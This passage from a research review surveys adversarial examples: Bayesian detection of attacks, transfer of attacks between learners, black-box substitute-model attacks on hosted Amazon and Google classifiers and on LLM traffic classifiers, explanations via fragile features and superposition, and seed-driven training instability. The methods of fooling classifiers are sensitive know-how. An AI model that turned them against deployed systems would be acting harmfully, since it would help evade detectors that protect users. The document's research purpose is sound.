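Feng and colleagues ran a similar test on Bayesian neural networks. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, discarded the most uncertain predictions first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. If every attack succeeds and the network classifies every clean image correctly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that discards all the clean images first scores 12.5%. The combined attack in the table uses 40 steps to make the answer wrong and 40 more to reduce the uncertainty.

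| Approximation | MNIST, one step | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, combined | FashionMNIST, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 41.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 28.9 |
| Variational, over weights | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 24.9 |
| Variational, over functions | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 24.2 |

Detection worked well against single-step gradient attacks, which helps explain the early optimism. PGD defeated most of the detectors even though it was optimized only to cause misclassification, because it often made the networks more confident in a wrong label than they had been in the right one. HMC was a partial exception, still doing better than random rejection on MNIST.

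Feng and colleagues also corrected a second 2018 study by Gal and Smith, which had reported that dropout uncertainty could be used to detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. The study's code applied softmax twice. It also clipped the noisy comparison images to almost pure black and white, which made the network unusually certain about them. Finally, it processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches using each batch's own statistics, which could reveal an image's group. After Feng and colleagues fixed these errors, detection was no better than chance.

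Attackers can also make a detector reject genuine inputs. Arce and colleagues trained a small variational network on MNIST digits and used its entropy to separate digits from images of letters. Changing the digits by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 raised their entropy so much that the network became nearly useless for telling them from letters. Making the network certain about letters was harder.

### Whether better inference would help

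HMC, the most accurate posterior approximation tested, gave the most reliable warnings, which is consistent with the argument that these networks failed because researchers only approximated their posteriors. But HMC gave no advantage in robust accuracy, with 0.6% on MNIST compared with 1.1% for the ordinary network.

The HMC runs may have been crude. In one configuration, Feng and colleagues discarded 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 steps of size 0.001 between samples. With the method's usual scaling, a weight that the data barely constrain would move by only about 0.02 from one sample to the next, so the 100 networks were probably very similar. This configuration reached about 96% clean accuracy, so it may not be the one used in the main comparison, where the network reached 99.3%. Feng and colleagues also ran HMC only on a network with about 100,000 weights and left open how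 larger networks would behave.

However, poor approximation cannot be the whole explanation, because the linear regressions had exact posteriors and small changes still moved their predictions a long way. More accurate sampling could reveal disagreement that a crude approximation misses, but it cannot remove a weakness that all the plausible models share. At the perturbation sizes that researchers usually test, Bayesian averaging has added essentially nothing to robust accuracy. Its clearest benefit is in detecting attacks. It often exposes weak ones and, with HMC on simple digits, still gives some warning of strong ones.

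Several groups have tried adversarial training with Bayesian neural networks. Feng and colleagues object that training on altered inputs replaces the data the posterior depends on, so the result no longer approximates the original model's posterior. Any robustness the network gains may come from the adversarial training rather than from Bayesian averaging.

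## Experiments on whether an attack made for one learner fools another, or a person

Attackers have fooled every kind of learner in the experiments so far, but the learners may have failed for different reasons. A decision tree may fail because its thresholds lie close to the data, and a linear classifier because thousands of tiny effects add up. Testing whether an attack transfers from one learner to another helps to show whether their weaknesses are related. If they are unrelated, a change designed against the first learner should harm the second no more than a random change of the same size. If it does much more harm than that, the two learners probably depend on some of the same patterns in the input.

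An attack can transfer between classifiers that overlap only slightly. For example, two linear classifiers might have 784 inputs and weights that are all the same size but may differ in sign. An attacker who knows only the first classifier moves every input by ε in the direction that raises its score. If the second classifier's weights have the same sign on 60% of the inputs, then 60% of the changes raise its score and 40% lower it, so its score rises by 20% of the largest possible shift. That largest shift is 28 times the typical effect of random changes of size ε, so the attack still has more than five times that typical effect.

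High transfer rates can also be misleading, because a large enough change makes an image unrecognizable to any classifier, and two models trained on the same examples may have learned the same accidental patterns from them.

### The 2016 study of five kinds of learner

Early studies of transfer nearly always involved at least one neural network. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested every pairing of a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree and a single-nearest-neighbour classifier. They trained each learner on 50,000 MNIST digits, altered 10,000 test digits to fool it, and tested the other learners on the altered digits.

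Papernot and colleagues had to adapt the attack to the learner. For the network and logistic regression, they took one step along the sign of the gradient, which moved each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the same step against a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which counts every training example but gives closer ones more weight. For the support vector machine, they moved the digit at right angles to the boundary of its correct class. For the tree, they looked for a nearby leaf with a different label and changed only the pixels tested on the path to it.

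These are the transfer rates that they quote, including the highest and lowest:

| Learner attacked | Learner tested | Altered digits misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Support vector machine | 91.43 |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42 |
| Logistic regression | Majority vote of all five | 44.14 |
| Each of the five | Decision tree | 47.20 to 89.29 |
| Each of the five | Network | 0.82 to 38.27 |

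The two ranges may include a learner's own adversarial examples, so their upper ends are not necessarily transfer rates.

Transfer was far from symmetrical. The network and the nearest-neighbour classifier resisted most attacks made for other learners, while the tree was the most vulnerable. Digits altered against logistic regression also transferred better than those altered against the network, except when the target was a network. The changes made against the tree were about a tenth as large as the rest, which made them less likely to fool other learners and explains part of the asymmetry.

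The 91.43% is the least surprising figure, because both models are linear and learned from the same digits. The tree's high rates are weak evidence of a shared cause. A change of 0.25 is 64 brightness steps, which is easy to see, and random changes that large might also push many digits across a tree's thresholds. Papernot and colleagues reported no comparison with random changes.

In a smaller experiment, Papernot and colleagues avoided one of these problems by splitting the training data into five non-overlapping sets of 10,000 digits and training one model of each kind on each set. With changes of 0.3, more than 94% of the adversarial examples transferred between any two logistic regressions, and at least 49% between any two networks. The models must have learned similar patterns from different digits, because quirks of a particular training set cannot explain this transfer. Transfer was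 weaker between two support vector machines, two trees or two nearest-neighbour classifiers.

### Attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues then used transferred attacks against two commercial services that trained classifiers for their customers. They uploaded the MNIST training set to each service and attacked the resulting classifier as an outsider would, by submitting digits and reading the labels it returned.

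They started with 100 digits, asked the service to label them, and trained a substitute model on the answers. They then moved each digit a short way in the direction that most changed the substitute's output for its label, asked for the labels of the new digits, and retrained. Each round doubled the number of examples, so three rounds took 800 queries and six rounds took 6,400. Finally, they altered the 10,000 test digits to fool the substitute, moving each pixel by 0.3, and submitted them to the service. The table gives the share that each service misclassified, in per cent:

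| Substitute | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19 | 88.94 |
| Network | 800 | 87.44 | 84.50 |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43 | 92.05 |
| Network | 6,400 | 96.78 | 97.17 |

Both services misclassified about 8% of digits before the attack. Papernot and colleagues tried to protect the Google classifier by adding adversarial examples to its training data, but attacks made with a new neural network substitute still fooled it on 94.2% of digits after three rounds and on all of them after six.

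The attacks showed that secrecy gave these services little protection, but they are less informative about transfer between different kinds of learner. According to Amazon's documentation, its classifier was a logistic regression, so the 96.19% measures transfer between two models of the same kind. Google did not disclose its method. Papernot later said in *Learning Securely*, in Communications of the ACM, that "for an adversary, sometimes just a small success rate is enough". A low rate is much less useful as evidence of a common cause, because random changes might achieve it too.

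In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated how many independent directions lead from an input to adversarial examples, and found a connected region with about 25 dimensions. Two different models shared a significant part of these regions. In a space with 784 dimensions, two flat 25-dimensional regions placed at random around the same image would almost certainly meet only at the image itself, so this overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

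### Newer tests between unlike learners

The 2016 results came from large changes to simple digits. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes to CIFAR-10 photographs to fool a deep network called VGG16. They then tested the altered photographs on older learners that receive a histogram of oriented gradients instead of the pixels. This hand-designed summary divides an image into small cells and counts the edges running in each direction. It discards so much detail that it might have removed the attack.

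The accuracies for one version of the summary, in per cent, were:

| Learner | Held-out images, unaltered | Main test, unaltered | Main test, 4/255 | Main test, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three nearest neighbours | 26.9 | 54.3 | 30.4 | 13.9 |
| Decision tree | 23.4 | 35.2 | 20.8 | 14.9 |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3 | 42.0 | 27.4 | 17.7 |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 33.4 | 74.3 | 31.0 | 13.2 |

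Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features give no inherent protection. However, their main test appears to use the learners' training images, which exaggerates the damage. The Gaussian support vector machine's accuracy dropped from 74.3% to 31.0% at a perturbation of 4/255, but it was only 33.4% on unaltered images it had not trained on. The attack may have done little more than stop it from recognising its training images. The same concern applies to the nearest-neighbour classifier, which can find the unaltered image itself among its stored examples.

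The linear support vector machine is better evidence, because it had memorised very little and still lost about 15 points. At 8/255, all four learners did much worse than on unfamiliar images, and two scored within four points of the 10% expected from guessing. Hsain and colleagues did not test random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones, so some of this loss may come from blurred or broken edges.

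PGD attacks made for VGG16 reduced its accuracy from 98% to about 1%, while a single gradient step reduced it to about 18%. But the single step transferred better, doing more harm than PGD in all 32 combinations of older learner and test setting, and also to a second deep network, AlexNet. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD exploits details specific to VGG16. Another possible reason is that the single step changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, while PGD may leave some pixels closer to their original values.

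Adversarial examples made for other learners can also fool language models. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tests language models that classify network traffic records, using examples made against boosted trees, a small neural network and logistic regression. Averaged over eight combinations of language model and data, examples made against logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time, and those made against boosted trees 50.1%. Individual results varied more, and on one data set the rates were 28.7% for the trees, 39.6% for the network and 34.3% for logistic regression.

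Attacks made against a linear model fool a language model as well as attacks made against boosted trees do. This suggests that the attacks rely on simple relations between the traffic measurements and the labels, which any competent learner would pick up, though the result, in the paper's words, "does not prove a mechanism". In tests by Djilani and colleagues on tabular data, transfer to tree ensembles ranged from almost complete to slight, depending on the source model and the data.

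### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that different learners share weaknesses because their training data contain patterns that predict the label but are fragile. Training rewards a model for using any predictive pattern, whether or not a person would notice it. Explanations based on concentration of measure imply that any classifier would be fragile, but on this account a classifier that ignored the fragile patterns could be robust.

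They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. For example, the sum of many inputs that each carry a little evidence about the class is non-robust, because an attacker can reverse its average correlation with the class by shifting every input slightly.

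To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person. For example, they took a picture of a dog, changed it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They altered and relabelled every training image this way, trained a new network on them, and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. In one version they chose each new label at random. In the other, every class had a fixed replacement, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat" and all the cats "deer".

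| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, fixed replacement labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With the fixed replacements, a network that learned the visible patterns would do even worse, because it would call new dogs "cats" and get almost everything wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned something from the tiny changes that also distinguishes real cats from real dogs.

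In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile patterns. They altered unrelated images until each one's activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of a chosen training image. An ordinary network trained on the altered images was accurate and fairly robust on the original test photographs. When they instead used an ordinary network to build the images, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data contain mainly robust patterns.

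They also trained five network designs on relabelled images made with the network ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images were fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as one would expect if transfer depends on learning the same fragile patterns.

### Objections to the fragile-patterns account

Gabriel Goh raised one of the two objections that Ilyas and colleagues discuss. He pointed out that altering an image towards a new class might add a little visible evidence for that class, so the network might not have learned from fragile patterns alone. He measured this leakage in the version with random labels and found that it could explain only a small amount of accuracy. It explains even less in the version with fixed replacement labels, where the visible patterns point to the wrong answer.

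Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious objection. He constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between models, and a network trained on these images, relabelled, did not become a good classifier. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit peculiarities of one model instead of predictive patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile patterns are sufficient to make a model vulnerable. Nakkiran's result also supports their explanation of transfer, since the examples that failed to transfer were also the ones that failed to produce a good classifier.

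*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, accepts that these patterns are not overfitted noise. People may not recognise them because human vision is not sharp enough, or because the patterns are spread across the whole image. If so, the models are right about the statistics of photographs but rely on different evidence than people do.

The models that learned from the relabelled images were all networks, which is an important gap when comparing learners. A kernel machine or a forest might learn much less from the same images. The explanation should apply to any learner that uses whatever predicts the label, but the direct evidence so far covers only networks.

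### Packing many features into few dimensions

In a newer explanation, the cause is inside the network. A layer with 500 units may have to represent thousands of features, such as fur, wheels or a particular texture. It can do so by giving each feature a direction in the space of unit activations, but at most 500 directions can all be at right angles to each other, so some must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It normally causes little trouble because few features are active at once.

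Suppose one feature's direction overlaps slightly with those of 100 others, so that each unit of any other feature adds 0.1 to the first feature's reading. If three of the others are active at a strength of 1, the reading is wrong by 0.3. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 each adds 1.0 to the reading. As in a linear classifier, the many small effects add up because the attacker chooses them to shift the reading in the same direction.

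*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses an artificial task in which the inputs give evidence for several classes and the right answer is the class with the largest total. That answer can be recalculated after any change to the inputs, and an attack counted only if it left the answer the same. A small linear network had to compress the inputs into fewer dimensions than there were classes. The attacks PGD found closely matched the best direction of attack that the theory predicts from the overlaps between the class directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

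The account also predicts that attacks should transfer better between networks when the data contain strong correlations. If certain inputs tend to be active together, training arranges their directions so that they interfere less. Strong correlations leave only one good arrangement, apart from rotations, which do not affect the overlaps, so separately trained networks have the same weaknesses. Transfer was 5% with uncorrelated inputs, 33% when the inputs were correlated in pairs, and 98% when a single cyclic pattern linked all the classes.

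On CIFAR-10, the evidence is weaker when the network's last layer has more dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues limited an image network's last layer to two dimensions and compared each attack's effect on the ten class scores with the effect predicted from the overlaps. Excluding the original and target classes, they found a correlation of 0.89, compared with only 0.16 when the layer had ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

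Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the main cause of adversarial vulnerability may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 units and found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition, while adversarial training reduced both. They think a network trained on the relabelled images learns real categories because the changes to those images activate interfering combinations of useful features.

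Gorton and Lewis have less direct evidence from ResNet18, a full-sized image network, because they could not control how tightly it packed its features. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active features. They found that the autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained networks, and interpret this as a sign of less packing. But if adversarial training makes a network ignore fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, the network would also have fewer features to represent, which would predict the same result.

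Superposition cannot be a cause shared by all fragile learners. Logistic regression on MNIST has 784 inputs and ten classes, so it does not have to pack features together, and a nearest-neighbour classifier has no hidden layer. Superposition may still make networks more fragile, or determine which of their fragile patterns an attacker can exploit most easily.

### Tests on people

If adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data, they might also affect human vision, which has learned from much the same visual world. Researchers cannot run PGD on a person, because people provide no gradient and their answers vary from one viewing to the next. Researchers therefore usually design the changes on networks and show the images to people, so these experiments test whether attacks transfer from networks to people.

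*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes that an attack on human vision should count as successful only if a small change can make a person see any chosen image as any chosen class, such as a picture of bananas as a crocodile. Finding images that people often get wrong is not enough, since everyone makes mistakes on hard images.

In the best-known experiment, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered images to fool several networks at once, after adding a layer that imitated the retina to each network. People then saw each image briefly and had to classify it quickly. According to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), the changes reduced human accuracy by about 10% when the images appeared for 60 to 70 milliseconds. When people had enough time, the changes generally did not reduce their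 accuracy. PGD did far more damage to VGG16, leaving it with about 1% accuracy in the experiment by Hsain and colleagues.

The brief display may matter because it leaves little time for later stages of visual processing to correct the first impression. The brain may then work more like an image network that passes signals in one direction only. The small effect therefore suggests some overlap between networks and the early stages of human vision, but people seem able to correct mistakes in a way that ordinary networks can't.

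Longer viewing does not always make people less susceptible to adversarial changes. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small changes designed on ordinary networks barely affected people, while those designed on adversarially trained networks strongly disrupted their judgement of what the image showed. This disruption was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The adversarially trained networks had trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 3.0, which would average about two brightness steps per value in a 224-by-224 colour image.

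This fits the fragile-patterns account well. Adversarial training discourages a network from using patterns that tiny changes can reverse, so an attacker has to alter the sturdier patterns that people also use. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* reports that even without such training, features people can identify occur naturally in the changes made by standard attacks.

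However, these results make it less clear what counts as a mistake. For photographs, the right answer is usually whatever people see, so if a change makes people see a different object, a network that gives the new answer has arguably made no mistake. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) finds that common attacks produce some images that fool people, so the labels used for scoring those images no longer match what people see. Researchers may therefore be counting some correct answers from the most robust networks as errors.

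People can also often predict a network's mistake without making it themselves. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes research in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would choose. For most of the images, they guessed correctly more often than chance. This suggests that people can detect some of the misleading evidence, but not that it fools them.

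### Single neurons in monkeys

Guo and colleagues (2022) studied individual neurons in primates rather than judgements. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* cites their finding that adversarial changes can affect these neurons, and takes it as a sign that more brain-like networks may still be vulnerable.

A monkey may be hard to fool even if some of its neurons are sensitive to an attack, because its judgement depends on many neurons, and a change that strongly affects one may have little effect on the rest or push some of them the opposite way. Likewise, an attacker can often alter the activity of one unit in a neural network without changing the final label. Still, the finding makes it less likely that the robustness of biological vision comes from each of its parts being robust.

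### How much of the cause is shared

The evidence for a common cause is strongest for networks. Models trained on separate sets of digits shared many weaknesses, and the experiment with relabelled images showed that some of these come from patterns that are useful on real photographs. Linear models probably share part of this cause, since attacks designed on logistic regression also work against very different targets, including language models.

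The evidence that trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers share fragile patterns with other learners is weaker. Changes made for other learners do fool trees, but trees are so sensitive to small shifts across their thresholds that they might fail without sharing any such patterns. In tests on digits, nearest-neighbour classifiers resisted most attacks made for other learners, which suggests that their own adversarial examples come largely from the positions of individual training examples. Comparing each transferred attack with random changes of the same size would help settle the question, as would training trees and kernel machines on the relabelled images.

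## Experiments that change the starting conditions of trained models

Training the same network twice on the same data usually produces different weights, because training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and the order of the examples, among other things. Choosing a "seed" fixes these numbers, though some software also adds tiny rounding differences that no seed controls. The experiments on networks mostly make small changes at random and compare the trained models, whereas Bayesian brittleness concerns a small change chosen for its effect.

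### Changing one weight by the smallest possible amount

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10 hundreds of times, varying one source of randomness at a time. Every source caused about the same amount of variation, so they looked for the smallest change that would cause that much. They fixed all the random numbers and changed only the last binary digit of one weight's starting value, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

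In one pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first pass through the training data, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. By the end, both networks were about 90% accurate. The table gives results over many such runs, where disagreement is the average share of test images that two finished networks label differently.

| Network and data | Standard deviation of accuracy, one digit changed (points) | Disagreement, one digit changed (%) | Disagreement, all random numbers changed (%) |
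|---|---|---|---|
| 14 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 18 layers, ImageNet | 0.09 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.035 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

Two of the 14-layer networks disagree about roughly 1,060 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, yet the number they get right typically varies by only 21. Disagreements that were close to random would produce about this much variation. If exactly one network were right about each of those images and a coin toss decided which, the totals would vary by about 23.

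In linear models, by contrast, changing one digit of a starting weight did not alter any test predictions. The usual loss function for a linear model is bowl-shaped, so training reaches the same lowest point from any starting weights. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back.

### When in training the sensitivity fades

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested when during training a small change to a network's weights matters most. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen step, copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights. Both versions then finished training with the same data and random numbers.

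Their main measure of the difference is the loss barrier. If θ and θ′ are the two sets of final weights and L is the training loss, the barrier is the largest value of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1. It shows how much worse a blend of the two networks is than one would expect from their separate losses. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks ended up in the same valley of the loss.

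Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training (about 125 steps into a run of 25,000). After the halfway point, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights produced any barrier. Raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) more gradually at the start and using a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but combining them did not remove the early sensitivity. The paper contradicts itself on whether larger batches of training examples help.

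Summers and Dinneen found a much slower decline. When they trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and then let the random numbers differ, the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the numbers differed from the start. However, their networks kept receiving different random numbers until training ended, while Kwok and colleagues made a single change. The studies also used different measures, and two networks with no barrier between them can still disagree about individual images.

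Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained image networks were generally much more stable when trained further on a new task, but language models were less predictable. The BERT model with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two language tasks, and longer pre-training also made the language model OLMo less stable when it learned to solve maths problems.

### Language models

*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar experiment on a language model with 77 million parameters. The researchers changed its weights by a nominal 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000 of 5,000, then trained the original and the altered copy on the same text. After 200 more steps, the two models differed on 35.7% of their top predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word) and on 16.2% of benchmark answers, although the loss hardly changed.

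The effect depended on when they made the change and on the model. These are the differences after 1,000 further steps, in per cent:

| | Small model, changed at step 2,000 | Small model, changed at step 4,000 | OLMo, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top predictions that differ | about 27 | 1 to 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Benchmark answers that differ | 13 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Generated texts that differ | 100 | 25 | 36 |

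Near-ties explain how so many predictions can change while the loss stays the same. If two words each have a probability of about 20%, a tiny shift can swap their order with almost no effect on the loss. Generated text is more sensitive, because one different word changes the context for every word after it.

The small model had many near-ties because it was weak. On one benchmark with two options per question, 28 of 200 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56%, only slightly better than guessing. OLMo's much lower figures are probably a better guide to how capable models behave, although OLMo, with 1.5 billion parameters, is still small by current standards.

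Liu and colleagues also devised a score to identify sensitive moments in training, but the learning rate predicted the final difference between the models' updates better, with a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.64 for the score. This suggests that small differences simply grow while training takes large steps.

Comparisons of whole training runs give mixed results. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds first became more alike, then diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, faster with increasing size, but the smaller ones never did. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a change in training method helped the same categories of task, and harmed the same others, across three seeds of a model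 with 3 billion parameters.

A seed can occasionally affect overall performance too. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a 410-million-parameter model that failed to learn with one particular seed. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), a language model fine-tuned with ten different seeds had an average recall (the share of relevant cases it finds) of 0.44 on one data set, with a standard deviation of 0.26.

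### Trees, variable selection and averaging

The statistician Leo Breiman studied this kind of instability with small changes to the training data instead of the initial weights. In *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* (Breiman, 1996), he calls a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in its predictors. In *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote* (Breiman, 1995), he found that subset selection, which keeps some variables and drops the rest, is unstable, while ridge regression, which keeps them all but penalises large weights, is very stable.

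Suppose two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and correlations of 0.51 and 0.50 with the outcome. A procedure that keeps only the variable more correlated with the outcome gives the first a weight of 0.51 and the second a weight of 0. If a few altered records swap the two correlations with the outcome, the weights swap as well. For someone who scores 1 on the first variable and 0 on the second, the prediction falls from 0.51 to 0. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 times the squared weights gives the variables weights of about 0.28 and 0.23, so the same swap lowers the prediction only from 0.28 to 0.23.

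Breiman also listed decision trees and neural networks as unstable and nearest neighbours as stable. A tree is unstable because its later tests depend on its first one. Suppose training puts the more accurate test first, and a test on income classifies 801 of 1,000 loan records correctly while a test on debt classifies 800. Changing the label of one record can reverse their order, and training then rebuilds the tree below the first test. Removing one of 1,000 examples from a five-nearest-neighbour classifier can affect only the inputs that have it among their five nearest, which is 0.5% of inputs on average.

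Breiman's remedy, bagging, draws many random samples of the training records with replacement, fits a tree to each sample and combines the predictions. In the loan example, suppose the two tests disagree about 101 records. Before the label changes, about 54% of the trees put income first, and afterwards about 46% do. A change that would have rebuilt a single tree now alters the first test in only about one tree in twelve. Random forests use the same idea.

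Summers and Dinneen found that averaging also reduces disagreement between networks on CIFAR-10, from 10.7% between single networks to 6.9% between averages of two and 2.0% between averages of twenty. Bagging does little for procedures that are already stable.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even when training always returns the same model, other models may fit the data almost as well and treat some people differently. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured this for linear classifiers, including ones that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. They used two measures:

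- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that switching to any one competing model would change.
- Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one competing model would change.

*Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) gives results for COMPAS, a set of records of US defendants. Among models at most one percentage point less accurate than the original, discrepancy was just over 17% and ambiguity was 44%. Because there are only two possible answers, a model that changes 17% of predictions and loses at most one percentage point of accuracy must correct at least 8% of predictions and turn at most 9% from right to wrong.

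Disagreement between models can also affect some groups more than others. Marx and colleagues found that competing models of violent reoffending gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants.

Black and Fredrikson's *Leave-one-out Unfairness* (2021) examines how much one person's presence in the training data affects predictions about others. They trained a network to decide whether two photographs show the same person, then retrained it without one randomly chosen image, keeping every source of randomness fixed. Accuracy changed by less than 2%, but 12% of the predictions changed. In one case, the network's confidence that two clearly different people were the same person was 84% with the image in the training data and 7% without it.

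In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, a meaningless change to one weight altered about as many answers as removing an image did. Removing the image may have set off the same instability, so these figures don't show that the image contained important information. For language models, *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) reports a null result from a pre-registered test of changing one training example.

### Random changes and chosen worst cases

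Discrepancy and ambiguity are worst-case measures, unlike seed experiments, which measure a typical effect. A solver searches for the competing models that change the most predictions, so the 17% for COMPAS is not how often two ordinary models would disagree. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) applies the same approach to training data. It defines a group of datasets that could plausibly have been the correct one and tests whether training on any of them would change a given prediction by more than a chosen amount. In one example, the prediction is $78,000 and no permitted dataset changes it by more than $10,000.

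The analysis by Marx and colleagues is close to the sensitivity analysis that Owhadi and colleagues criticise, but it sets a different requirement for competing models. Marx and colleagues consider only models that are nearly as accurate as the original, and even the one that changes the most predictions leaves about 83% of the COMPAS predictions unchanged. An altered Bayesian model only has to be close to the original before the data are observed, however badly it then explains them.

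Networks and Bayesian models are therefore fragile in different ways. A random change to one weight is enough to alter many of a network's individual answers, but it usually leaves overall accuracy about the same. Bayesian brittleness requires a carefully chosen change, which can reverse the whole conclusion. Instability in networks also builds up over many training steps, which makes it more like chaos. Simple models of chaos predict exponential growth, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the barriers nor the distances between weights grew exponentially.

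### Whether the two sensitivities go together

Reducing a network's sensitivity to its inputs can make it more sensitive to its training data. Black and Fredrikson found that removing one training example affected up to five times as many predictions with adversarial training as without it. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label, also protects against attacks but generally had no effect on this instability.

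Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found that adversarially trained networks agreed with each other less on ordinary images than standard networks did, but more relative to the range that the networks' accuracies allowed. Adversarial training lowered accuracy, for example from 75.8% to 62.8% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which leaves more room for disagreement. The compared networks had different designs, so this is weaker evidence about starting conditions.

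Training choices can also affect robustness. In *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), accuracy under a PGD attack varied by 5.5 percentage points across models trained on photographs of faces, almost five times as much as ordinary accuracy did. Network design had the largest influence, so random seeds account for only part of the variation.

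None of these studies compares different kinds of learner on both sensitivity to starting conditions and adversarial vulnerability, so there is no direct evidence that the more sensitive learners are also easier to fool. Linear models can be easy to fool without being sensitive to their starting conditions. Changing a digit in one starting weight had no effect on their predictions, but Szegedy and colleagues reduced a linear classifier to zero accuracy with small changes to images of digits. Random forests are a less extreme example. Averaging makes them more stable than single trees, but Kantchelian and colleagues found them extremely easy to fool.

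## Observations of spam filters and malware detectors in use

In the attacks described so far, researchers targeted models that they controlled or had rented. Spammers were fooling statistical filters for profit well before anyone attacked a deep network. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports that spammers had learned to insert innocent words into their messages and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation. The standard filter at the time was naive Bayes, which had worked well until spammers adapted to it.

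### How a naive Bayes filter adds up evidence

A naive Bayes filter learns from labelled email how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate messages. It then gives a new message the score

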